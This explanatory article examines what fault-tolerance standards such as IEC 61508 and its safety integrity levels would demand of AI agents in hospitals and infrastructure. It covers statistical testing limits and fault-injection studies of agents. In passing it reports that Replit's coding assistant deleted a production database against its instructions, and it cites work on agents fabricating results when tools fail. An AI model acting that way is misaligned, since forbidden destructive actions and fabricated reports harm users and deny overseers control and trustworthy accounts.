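# What fault-tolerance standards would require of AI agents in medicine and infrastructure

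## Faults, failures and safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. For example, a sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before its windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation guards against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it doesn't detect or respond to anything. Both examples come from a guide by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004), which publishes the field's main standard, IEC 61508. Engineers in this field assume that parts will break and that people will make mistakes in specifying and programming them, and they design for both.

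That assumption changes what counts as good performance. Suppose a hospital uses software to prepare drug orders, and 999 orders in 1,000 are right. One night the link to the laboratory stops updating, and for six hours the software calculates doses for kidney patients from old blood results. The yearly average hardly changes, but the errors all fall within those six hours and affect the patients least able to tolerate a wrong dose. Similarly, a controller at a waterworks may hold chlorine at the right level for years until the chlorine sensor sticks at a low reading and the controller, as programmed, keeps adding chlorine. An operator who knows only that the plant stayed within limits for 99.9% of all hours doesn't know what happens when the sensor fails.

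An AI agent is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools or equipment. Ordinary software also acts and has bugs. But the chlorine controller takes in one number and puts out another, while an agent takes in free text, records and images, so nobody can list its possible inputs in advance. Because an agent works through many steps, it can misread something early on and base later steps on the mistake. Two runs on the same case may give different answers, or reach the same answer by different routes. An agent also has permission to send the order or open the breaker.

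Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object to grading AI agents by their average success rate. An agent that always fails on the same few tasks gets the same average as one that fails equally often at random, and a badly formatted reply and a deleted file each count as one failure. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. They leave safety out when they combine their measures into an overall reliability score, because otherwise an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the other 1% could still score well.

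### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the terms engineers use to distinguish failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input or condition activates it.

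In the hospital example, two faults start the chain. The programmers never made the software check how old a blood result is, and this fault lay dormant as long as results arrived on time. Then the laboratory link stopped working, which was a fault outside the software. Together they caused an error, a stale kidney value in the software's working state. No patient has been harmed yet, and none will be if a fresh value overwrites the stale one or if no order depends on it. The software fails once it sends an order with a dose calculated from the stale value. For the hospital as a whole, though, this failure is only a fault in one component, and a pharmacist who notices the wrong dose stops the chain there.

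Fault tolerance means avoiding failures while faults are present. The system has to detect the error and recover from it by returning to a saved earlier state (rollback), moving to a new state without the error (rollforward), or having enough redundancy to mask it. Agents make both detection and recovery harder. An order based on a stale value looks like any other order, so it is harder to detect than a crashed pump, which stops responding. Rollback can restore a computer's state, but it can't remove a drug from a patient's body.

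Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by whether a system does what it is for, not by whether it meets its written specification. By that standard, the chlorine controller failed even though it followed its program. People often recognise such failures only from their consequences, and may still dispute them. Agents leave more room for dispute because their specification may be only a page of instructions in ordinary language.

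Reliability, availability and safety are also distinct properties. Reliability is continuity of correct service, availability is readiness for correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. A control-room display that drops out for one second thirty times a day is available more than 99.9% of the time but very unreliable. Availability and safety can conflict. A chemical plant that shuts down at every doubtful reading is very safe but produces little, so its owner has to trade one property against the other.

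That trade-off does not work for a ventilator. A ventilator that followed the same rule and switched itself off at any doubtful reading might never force a wrong breath into a patient, but a patient who cannot breathe unaided would die. Safety here includes availability, and a designer who counts only how often the machine does something wrong has left out the main hazard, which is that it stops working.

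### IEC 61508, step by step

The current edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), replaced the first edition from 1998. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains why industry wanted the standard. Before the 1980s, simple relays carried out the logic of protection systems. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety professionals doubted that they were suitable, because software was less transparent, its faults could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered them, and it was too easy to change. Industry responded by agreeing on how to build and check such systems. People now raise similar objections to AI agents, and the earlier experience is a reason not to treat these objections as final. But part of the solution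 then was to keep safety programs simple enough to verify in full, and nobody can fully verify a large neural network.

Work under the standard begins with a hazard analysis of the equipment and its ordinary control system, before anyone adds protection. In one common method, specialists go through the design section by section and combine each quantity, such as pressure or flow, with guide words such as "more", "no" and "reverse". For a pressure tank, they might consider how "more pressure" could occur and find that an outlet valve could close by mistake and cause an explosion. They estimate how often this would happen and how bad it would be, and compare the result with the risk that the authorities or the company will tolerate.

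If the risk is too high, they may define a safety function, a specified action that prevents or limits that hazard. IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor loses power and a brake stops the blade within one second. The requirement specifies a trigger, an action and a deadline, so a technician can test it by measuring how far the cover is lifted and how long the blade takes to stop.

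How surely must the function work? Lundteigen takes a tank that would exceed its design pressure once in five years, where the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. The required risk reduction factor is the first frequency divided by the second:

(1/5) ÷ (1/10,000) = 2,000

If the design relies on a single safety function, that function may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Designers can also split the requirement between a safety function that fails at most once in 100 demands and a second measure that fails at most once in 20. Both would then fail together at most once in 2,000 demands (1/100 × 1/20), but only if no single cause can disable both.

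The standard sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. It has one table for low-demand functions, which must act less than once a year on average, and another for functions that must act more often or that run continuously as part of normal operation. The table below shows both, with each band also converted into a plainer quantity.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure |
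|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 years |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 years |

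The tank's single function, at 5 × 10⁻⁴, needs SIL 3. In the shared arrangement, the function is exactly on the border between two levels, and Lundteigen chooses the stricter one, SIL 2. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic to build and operate, but many railway signalling functions meet it.

In layers of protection analysis, a common method for dividing up the required risk reduction, the ordinary control system can count for a factor of ten at most, because a higher figure would rate it above the minimum for a purpose-built safety function. It counts for nothing where its own malfunction caused the dangerous event. An AI agent that ran equipment from the control room without being part of the safety system would come under the same cap, however well it scored on benchmarks.

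The SIL also constrains the architecture. Designers must show by calculation that the whole function stays within its SIL's band. They must also provide a minimum level of redundancy regardless of the result, because optimistic failure rates are easy to find. If any two of three sensors can trigger a shutdown, for example, the system still works after one sensor fails dangerously. Devices with well-known failure modes need less redundancy than complex ones. In Lundteigen's example, 85% of a complex pressure transmitter's failures are either safe or detected in time. The transmitter can be used alone at SIL 1, but SIL 2 requires two. If that share were below 60%, it could not be used alone at any level. Programmable controllers usually count as complex because nobody can determine all their failure modes with certainty, and a computer running an AI agent would surely count as complex for the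 same reason.

Engineers then check the output of each development step against the specification it started from (verification) and test whether the finished installation serves its purpose (validation). An independent assessor, often from another company, reviews how they did all this. IEC 61511, the sister standard for the process industry, requires such an assessment before start-up and periodically during operation, for example every five years.

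After start-up, the owner records and classifies failures and recalculates the failure probability from experience. If the result is no longer within the band, the owner replaces equipment or tests it more often. While a safety function is out of service, another measure has to take its place.

After a modification, engineers return to whichever phase of this lifecycle it affects and repeat the work from there. Lundteigen warns that a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate failure data from the field. This is awkward for agents when a supplier replaces the underlying model remotely. By the standard's logic, the new model has no service history, even if it is better. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, recommends in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that organisations extend configuration control, as necessary,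 to data, the development of the AI algorithm and third-party code.

### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 treats hardware and software failures differently because they have different causes, so an agent's level cannot simply be read off from its measured error rate, even though the bands are numerical. Random hardware failures come from physical processes such as corrosion. Among a thousand identical valves, some will stick this year and others later, at a rate that engineers can estimate from records. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in a specification or a program, which is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the same conditions recur.

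Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. A numerical demonstration that a function meets its SIL target is generally possible only for random hardware failures, according to *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*, an IEC explanation reprinted on the website of the automation company Omron. Assessors therefore have to judge software by the methods used to develop it.

This is why the standard has long tables of methods. At every SIL, it highly recommends that a team writing software from scratch use certified tools and a strongly typed programming language, in which the compiler can catch many mistakes. At SIL 3 and 4, it adds systematic or computer-aided analysis of the error-prone parts of the language. A team that leaves out a highly recommended method has to explain why.

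A neural network falls on the software side of this line. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, which are set by training and do not corrode. A language model often varies its answer from one run to the next, mostly because it draws words at random from a probability distribution. This can look like the randomness of hardware, but the weights and the input fix the distribution. If the weights favour a wrong dose for some kind of patient, every copy of the model in every hospital has the same tendency. Conventional software can also have faults that are always present but cause failures engineers struggle to reproduce, because the failures depend on intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests. Avižienis and colleagues call these elusive faults.

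Running an agent on many cases and counting its failures gives a failure rate. This is worth doing, though the upper safety integrity levels require an enormous number of cases. But the rate describes only the mixture of cases in the test. If a sensor fails or the hospital changes its record format, the mixture changes and the rate may change too. Valve makers have a milder version of this problem, since salt air speeds up corrosion, but they can list the environments in which a valve will operate, while nobody can make such a list for free text.

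Judging an agent by its development methods is no easier. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI in safety functions, and says AI lacks software properties that the standard treats as important. Training data take the place of an explicit specification, so there is little to check the result against. Reviewers cannot inspect a learned function the way they inspect code, and it is too complex to verify fully. It may also behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete. Lundteigen grants that training may let a system handle more situations than its designers initially encountered, which could make it safer.

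The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while critical subsystems can have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The comparison is loose, because errors per image and dangerous failures per hour are different quantities and many misread images would harm nobody. Still, changing the units would not close a gap of seven orders of magnitude, and the report concludes that statistical learning alone cannot realistically bridge it. The IET accepts that AI techniques differ from those in conventional safety standards and wants developers to fill the gap with alternative safety arguments. How far they can do so depends on the kind of AI, which a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, addresses.

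### Why a model cannot have a SIL

A SIL is a property of a safety function, not of a system or any part of one, according to Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*, another reprint from the IEC. A "SIL 2 model" therefore has no meaning in the standard, though suppliers do quote SILs for their products and a buyer might well ask for one. A SIL 2 component is one that designers may use in functions up to SIL 2. Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* gives two ways for a component to qualify: the design methods that the standard requires for the level, or a sufficient record of use. Omron also notes that a function made up entirely of suitable parts can still miss its target if, for example, someone installs one of them wrongly.

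A safety function runs from the sensor through the logic to the device that acts, and IEC includes any critical actions of a human operator. If a language model drafts letters to family doctors about appointment times, there is no safety function, so no SIL applies. If the same model has to stop an opioid infusion when a patient's breathing slows below a set rate, the SIL applies to the whole action of stopping the infusion in time. That includes the breathing sensor, the network, the pump and, if someone has to confirm, the nurse.

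When one system carries out several safety functions without enough independence between them, the entire system has to meet the requirements of the highest SIL among them. This makes compliance harder for general-purpose agents, because much of their appeal is that one system does many jobs.

An agent that only gives advice can still be a safety-related system. The IEC's examples of such systems include decision-support tools whose wrong results affect safety, as well as railway signalling and the dose control of radiotherapy machines. If a doctor or dispatcher has to catch the agent's mistakes, that person's vigilance is part of the safety function, and someone has to show that it is good enough.

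The concept causes confusion even among engineers. Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, complains that the standards derive SILs differently and that none explains the idea satisfactorily, so people often apply it inconsistently or where it does not belong. A SIL in an AI supplier's brochure therefore means very little unless the supplier also names the safety function and the standard.

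### Fail-safe and fail-operational designs

A protection system needs a safe state in which to put the equipment, meaning a condition where the hazard is absent or acceptably controlled. For the blade under its cover, the safe state is standstill, and for the tank, it is a closed inlet valve. A fail-safe design enters the safe state after a fault. Typically, the shutdown valves close when they lose power, so a dead controller has the same result as a deliberate stop.

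A fail-operational design keeps delivering the service after a fault, perhaps in a reduced form. Much of medicine and infrastructure needs this because people's lives depend on the service. The National Academies list life support, power grid control, water treatment and emergency call systems among safety-critical systems, and in each of these an abrupt stop is itself a hazard. The need for fail-operational design depends more on a system's function than on its industry. A radiotherapy machine can switch off its beam at any sign of a fault, since the patient can usually come back for the missed dose, but a ventilator must keep running because the patient needs it to breathe.

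Fail-operational designs cost more because they need a second way of delivering the service that takes over in time and does not share the fault that stopped the first. A common provision for AI agents is to stop and hand the case to a person. This is a sound fail-safe design when the service can wait, but otherwise safety depends on whether a competent person is there, understands the situation and has time to act. An agent that halts and suddenly leaves a dispatcher with forty open emergency calls, for example, has not reached a safe state.

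## How much testing a failure-rate target needs

Two papers from 1993 worked out how long a program has to run before its record can show that it meets a very low failure-rate target. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* with flight control in mind, while Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* covered critical software in general. Neither paper is about machine learning, but both analyze what a tester can learn by watching a program succeed or fail, and testers have little other evidence about a large neural network.

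Software can be given a failure rate even though its failures are systematic. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that nobody knows beforehand which conditions will trigger a failure or when those conditions will arise in service, and that the probability of failure describes this uncertainty.

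### The zero-failure rule

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each case, independently of the other cases. It gets through one case with probability 1 − p, and through n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below p, a tester needs a run of successes so long that an agent as bad as p would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

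(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is close to −p, so n must be at least about 3/p. For 99% confidence, the minimum is about 4.6/p. If the agent fails once during the test, 95% confidence requires about 4.7/p cases in total.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies the rule to the upper limit of each SIL. The table gives the paper's figures for 95% confidence, with the hours also converted into years.

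| SIL | Low demand: upper limit per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Continuous: upper limit per hour | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million hours (340 years) |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |

The number of demands needed for testing is sometimes manageable. Real demands are rare, but testers can stage thousands of them. In the early 1990s, nuclear experts could not agree that the protection software for Britain's Sizewell B reactor would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant then found that a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Bishop and colleagues recount that regulators accepted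 that figure on other evidence, and that extensive statistical testing later supported it.

To show that it meets even SIL 1 in continuous control, a single controller would have to run without a dangerous failure for longer than most equipment lasts.

### The two arguments of 1993

Butler and Finelli considered a typical flight-control requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy would take an average of 1.1 million years to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and they thought cost rarely allowed more than ten copies.

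Butler and Finelli then tried two shortcuts. The first was to use reliability growth models, which estimate the latest version's failure rate from how much the program has improved as programmers fixed each bug they found. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. Extending that trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last one would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

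The other shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and do so independently, two or more fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But a tester who can't assume independence has to measure how often two versions fail together. Those joint failures must be as rare as system failures, so measuring them takes about as much testing as measuring the system's failure rate directly.

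Littlewood and Strigini asked what a perfect record entitles someone to believe. If an observer with no prior opinion sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, they calculated, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, then, there is an even chance that the program will fail within the next 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, it must already have run for 10⁹ hours without failing. Someone who tests a program for only 1,000 hours can conclude that its median life is a million hours only if they essentially believed that before the test.

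Combining other kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect it to justify so strong a belief. If a development method has succeeded in n projects out of n, an observer who started with no knowledge of its success rate can put the chance of another success at only (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so ten successes still leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Debugging brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause failures most often are found first. In one command and control system, testers had to increase the total running time nearly twelvefold to make the mean time to failure 3.7 times as long.

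They argued that the makers of such reliable software could not know they had built it until after a great deal of use, but they did not claim that building it was impossible. They advised designing plants and vehicles so that nobody needs software to be that reliable. They cited a British nuclear guideline that did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software.

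### What the rule takes for granted

The rule holds if the test cases come from real use, the system stays the same, and somebody notices every failure, but all three conditions are hard to meet with agents.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones. They illustrate why with software that has a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software then stops doing its critical job. The supplier's operating records contain no such cases, so a customer who occasionally sends that combination will see failures that nobody would expect from the records.

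An agent that reads free text has countless combinations of this kind, and nobody designed them. Even an ordinary change in the mix of cases can greatly change its failure rate. Suppose a dispatch agent mishandles 1 emergency call in 10,000 when it has the caller's location and 1 in 50 when it doesn't. If 0.1% of the test calls lack a location, its overall failure rate is about 1 in 8,300. If a phone company then changes its network and 5% of calls arrive without a location, the rate rises to about 1 in 900, although the agent is the same. Users also change how they write to an agent once they know what gets a quick answer.

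The second condition covers much more than the model. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposal for recording evidence about AI systems, defines the system under test as the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory, safeguards and surroundings. A hospital that gives its agent access to a new drug database has changed the system, even if the model stays the same. Memory is a further problem because Ladkin and Littlewood require software to start each trial from the same state or behave as if it did. An agent that carries notes from one patient to the next therefore does not produce independent trials.

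If a supplier replaces the model without telling anyone, users may overestimate how much evidence they have for its reliability. Say a clinic has logged 3,000 successes in a row and concludes that its agent fails less than once in 1,000 cases, unaware that the supplier switched models after the first 2,000. The current model has only 1,000 successes behind it, which support a limit of 3 failures in 1,000 cases. Without the date of the switch, the clinic can't tell how many cases count. The new model may well be better on average, but Littlewood and Strigini's warning about bug fixes applies to it too: a change can introduce a new fault, and there is no upper limit on how much that fault can reduce reliability.

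Srivastava would attach to each piece of evidence the exact configuration, an expiry date and a list of the parts it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. This seems sensible, though Srivastava has not yet tested whether it improves decisions. The scheme also depends on the supplier disclosing changes. It is hard to tell which evidence remains valid after a language model is updated, because the same weights produce all of its behaviour.

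The third condition may be the hardest to meet. *AI Assurance* (2026), a paper on testing business AI systems, warns that the most dangerous AI failures are wrong answers that look right. If reviewers catch only a fraction d of failures, the number of apparently failure-free cases needed rises from 3/p to 3/(dp). Reviewers who notice one failure in ten need 30,000 such cases to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

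Sometimes nobody can tell afterwards whether a decision was right. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that makes a self-driving car brake. If no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. The same difficulty arises when an agent withholds a drug and the patient recovers. Salako and Muhammad also show that logs which count failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

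### How far the limit stretches

Researchers have spent three decades looking for ways around the rule. One of the most developed is conservative Bayesian inference, which also uses evidence from before the test. Ordinary Bayesian methods require the assessor to choose a complete probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and the result depends heavily on that choice when a test produces few or no failures. In the conservative version, the assessor states only one or two beliefs about the failure rate, and the method uses the distribution that gives the worst result among all those that fit these beliefs.

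Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. For a test without failures, their result comes down to a short formula. If the assessor is confident to degree θ that the failure rate meets a strict design goal ε, then showing with 95% confidence that it is below a looser limit p takes about

n = ln(19(1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

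At θ = 0.9, the numerator is 0.75, compared with 3 in the simple rule. To show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States, the simple rule requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million, because the method gives full weight to the assessor's doubt. The same 90% confidence would reduce the 34,000 years required for SIL 4 to about 8,600.

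Strong prior beliefs reduce the testing needed more when the target is modest. Bishop and colleagues imagine an expert who is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. Before any testing, the expert must allow for an average failure probability of about 1 in 95, since the remaining 1% of doubt includes the possibility that the system always fails. After only 50 successful demands, this falls to about 1 in 1,750. But nearly all of that assurance comes from the expert's initial belief, and no amount of testing can take the figure below 1 in 2,000 unless the expert states a further belief.

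Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% or 99% confidence in an agent could come from simple safety subsystems, without machine learning, that engineers can verify in the traditional way. A hospital could put a conventional program between the agent and the pharmacy to block any dose above a fixed maximum. That would justify strong confidence that gross overdoses would be blocked, but no confidence that a dose within the maximum was right for the patient. The method also usually assumes that trials are independent, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which small departures from that assumption changed the results significantly.

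Conservative methods can also let some evidence from before a change count after it, though often less than hoped. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death when the company releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. At 99% certainty, the new version needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. That is far more than the first version needed, because the assessor had strong grounds for confidence in the first design but can judge the second only by comparison with it.

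*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studied an unchanged car moving from winter to summer driving. If one were 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work. If an agent's supplier says only that the new model scores higher on benchmarks, it is hard to see what would justify 99% confidence that it is no more dangerous than the old one.

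A simpler answer is to run many copies in parallel, which is far cheaper for software agents than for the aircraft computers of 1993. A million copies could accumulate the 34,000 years of testing needed for SIL 4 in less than two weeks. But each copy has to be tested on different cases drawn from real use. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so running a million copies through the same 3,000 cases amounts to little more than 3,000 trials.

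Simulation can supply the extra cases and run them faster than real time. Butler and Finelli noted that this works for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million-year test would take 1.3 years. Many agents are slow in this sense. An agent that makes one safety-related decision an hour and has to meet the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour would need 300 million simulated decisions. If each decision took a minute, 10,000 copies would finish in three weeks.

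Fast simulation therefore removes much of the 1993 objection about time, but somebody still has to judge the answers, as Butler and Finelli noted. Reviewing 300 million decisions at two minutes each would take people 10 million hours, or more than 5,000 working years. An AI judge could do it quickly, but it would miss any failures it shares with the agent. The simulator also has to produce the kinds of cases that occur in real use. If it never generates a kind that makes up one in 10,000 real cases, no number of simulated successes can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats testing a complete system sufficiently as something that may be feasible if testers can automate the tests or have high confidence in a realistic simulation.

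Targeted simulation requires fewer tests when engineers already know the hazard. Suppose stale blood results affect one order in 1,000. If the agent handles 3,000 simulated orders with stale results and makes no dangerous mistake, its failure rate on such orders is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Stale results then account for less than one dangerous failure per million orders overall. Random testing would need 3 million orders to support the same limit. The thousandfold reduction applies only to that hazard, and only if the estimate of how often it occurs is right.

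Aircraft makers cannot test for a whole fleet's lifetime before certification. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how they might instead build confidence in stages, using evidence from real flights. Development and perhaps 1,000 test flights need only provide enough confidence for the first six months of a small fleet's operation. If those months pass without failure, they help to justify operating more aircraft for the next six.

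When an agent's record is the only evidence of its reliability, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of the risk. After 10,000 cases without failure, the agent has about a 91% chance of handling the next 1,000 without failure, but only a 10% chance of reaching 100,000 in total. Expanding its use in smaller steps doesn't change the 10% figure, but it lets the operator stop after the first failure, before thousands of copies repeat it. The agent also has to stay the same long enough to build up a record. A clinic that handles 100 cases a day and receives a new model every month has to start a new record after about 3,000 cases. Unless it can justify carrying over evidence from earlier models, its own records will never support a claimed failure rate much below 1 in 1,000.

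## AI agents tested under injected faults

An agent may work well for months before its link to the laboratory fails or a database returns half a record, and its earlier successes are little evidence of how it will respond. Fault injection lets testers cause such faults on purpose instead of waiting for them. Its value depends on which faults they choose, so it helps to know which ones agents encounter in practice.

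### Faults in agent software

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examines faults in AI agent projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs. The researchers searched for Python projects with more than 1,000 stars (a rough sign of popularity) and at least 30 reported issues, and kept 40 after a final check. They used keyword filters and then the language model GPT-4.1 to narrow the projects' closed bug reports and accepted code changes to 13,602 items. They analysed a random sample of 385 by hand and sorted the faults into 34 types in four groups.

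| Group | Faults | Largest category in the group | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 | Exchanges with the language model (48) | The software miscounts the text it has sent to the model |
| Context and memory | 67 | Interpreting input (59) | A program expects several values, receives nothing and crashes |
| Tools and integration | 62 | Files, databases and other shared resources (21) | A wrong database setting makes a search fail |
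| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Software dependencies and installation (72) | An outside library changes and the agent stops working |

The group counts add up to 370, so 15 faults are missing from the breakdown. About two in five of those 370 concern ordinary infrastructure and could affect any program. The most common root cause, at 28%, was a mismatch between data formats. The format of a language model's text can vary, but the receiving database or tool accepts only an exact format.

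Another 47 faults were in the code that should detect and report failures. MindsDB, a tool that connects AI to databases, failed to pass on errors from a deletion, so an agent relying on it could continue as though the records had been deleted.

When Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 developers, 84% said the list covered the faults they had encountered. Some wanted more on semantic failures, in which an output has the right form but the wrong meaning. A list built from bug reports will probably always include too few of these, because people report crashes but often don't notice a wrong figure that looks right. A hospital also can't use the counts to estimate how often each fault will occur, because nobody recorded how many hours the software had run.

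### How testers inject a fault

Engineers injected faults into computers long before AI agents existed. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) traces one modern form, chaos engineering, to Netflix, whose engineers deliberately broke parts of their live service to see whether the rest kept working.

To test an agent, engineers put a small program between the agent and its tools. The program passes most requests on, but sometimes it returns a timeout, an error message or altered data instead. They run the same tasks with and without faults and compare the results.

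A test is easier than it looks if its planned faults don't take effect. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford planned a fault in each of 2,100 runs for *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026). In 118 of them, the agent never made the request that would have triggered the fault. In another 84, the fault occurred but changed nothing, for instance because it was supposed to drop rows from a result that had only one row.

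### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks, the first of which was 165 questions from a larger collection called GAIA. An agent answers these by browsing the web, running code and reading files. In the second set, τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the other 26.

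Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. It also attempted the tasks with reworded instructions, with changed data formats (such as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00), and with faults injected into tool calls with a probability of 0.2.

Rabanser and colleagues used the results to calculate twelve measures in four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with disturbances. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its success. Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule, for example by refunding the wrong amount, with how serious the breach is.

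Outcome consistency is the measure that compares successes and failures across repeated runs. If T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent solves task t, then

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

An agent's outcome consistency on a task is 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an agent performs well. The weakest agent on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* solves only 16.7% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80.

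An earlier version of the paper used a wrong formula for outcome consistency. It divided the variance of an agent's runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate, but it calculated the runs' variance with an estimate meant for inferring a whole population from a small sample. For five runs, that estimate is a quarter too large, so the ratio exceeded 1 whenever the runs disagreed. The score then came out negative, and the software set it to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored the same as one that succeeded three times. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported scores of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, a blog post about that version. After the correction, Princeton University lists scores of 55% to 87% for a slightly different set of models.

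Fault robustness is the success rate with injected faults, A_f, divided by the success rate without them, A₀, with a maximum of 1:

R = min(A_f ÷ A₀, 1)

An agent that drops from 80% to 76% scores 0.95, and so does one that drops from 20% to 19%.

Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA across two years of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Reliability rose less than accuracy partly because it had much less room to rise. The agent that solves 16.7% of tasks already has an overall reliability of 0.69, and the best agent has 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be as hard as the last, so they don't expect agents to reach full reliability in three years, as a straight line through the earlier results would suggest.

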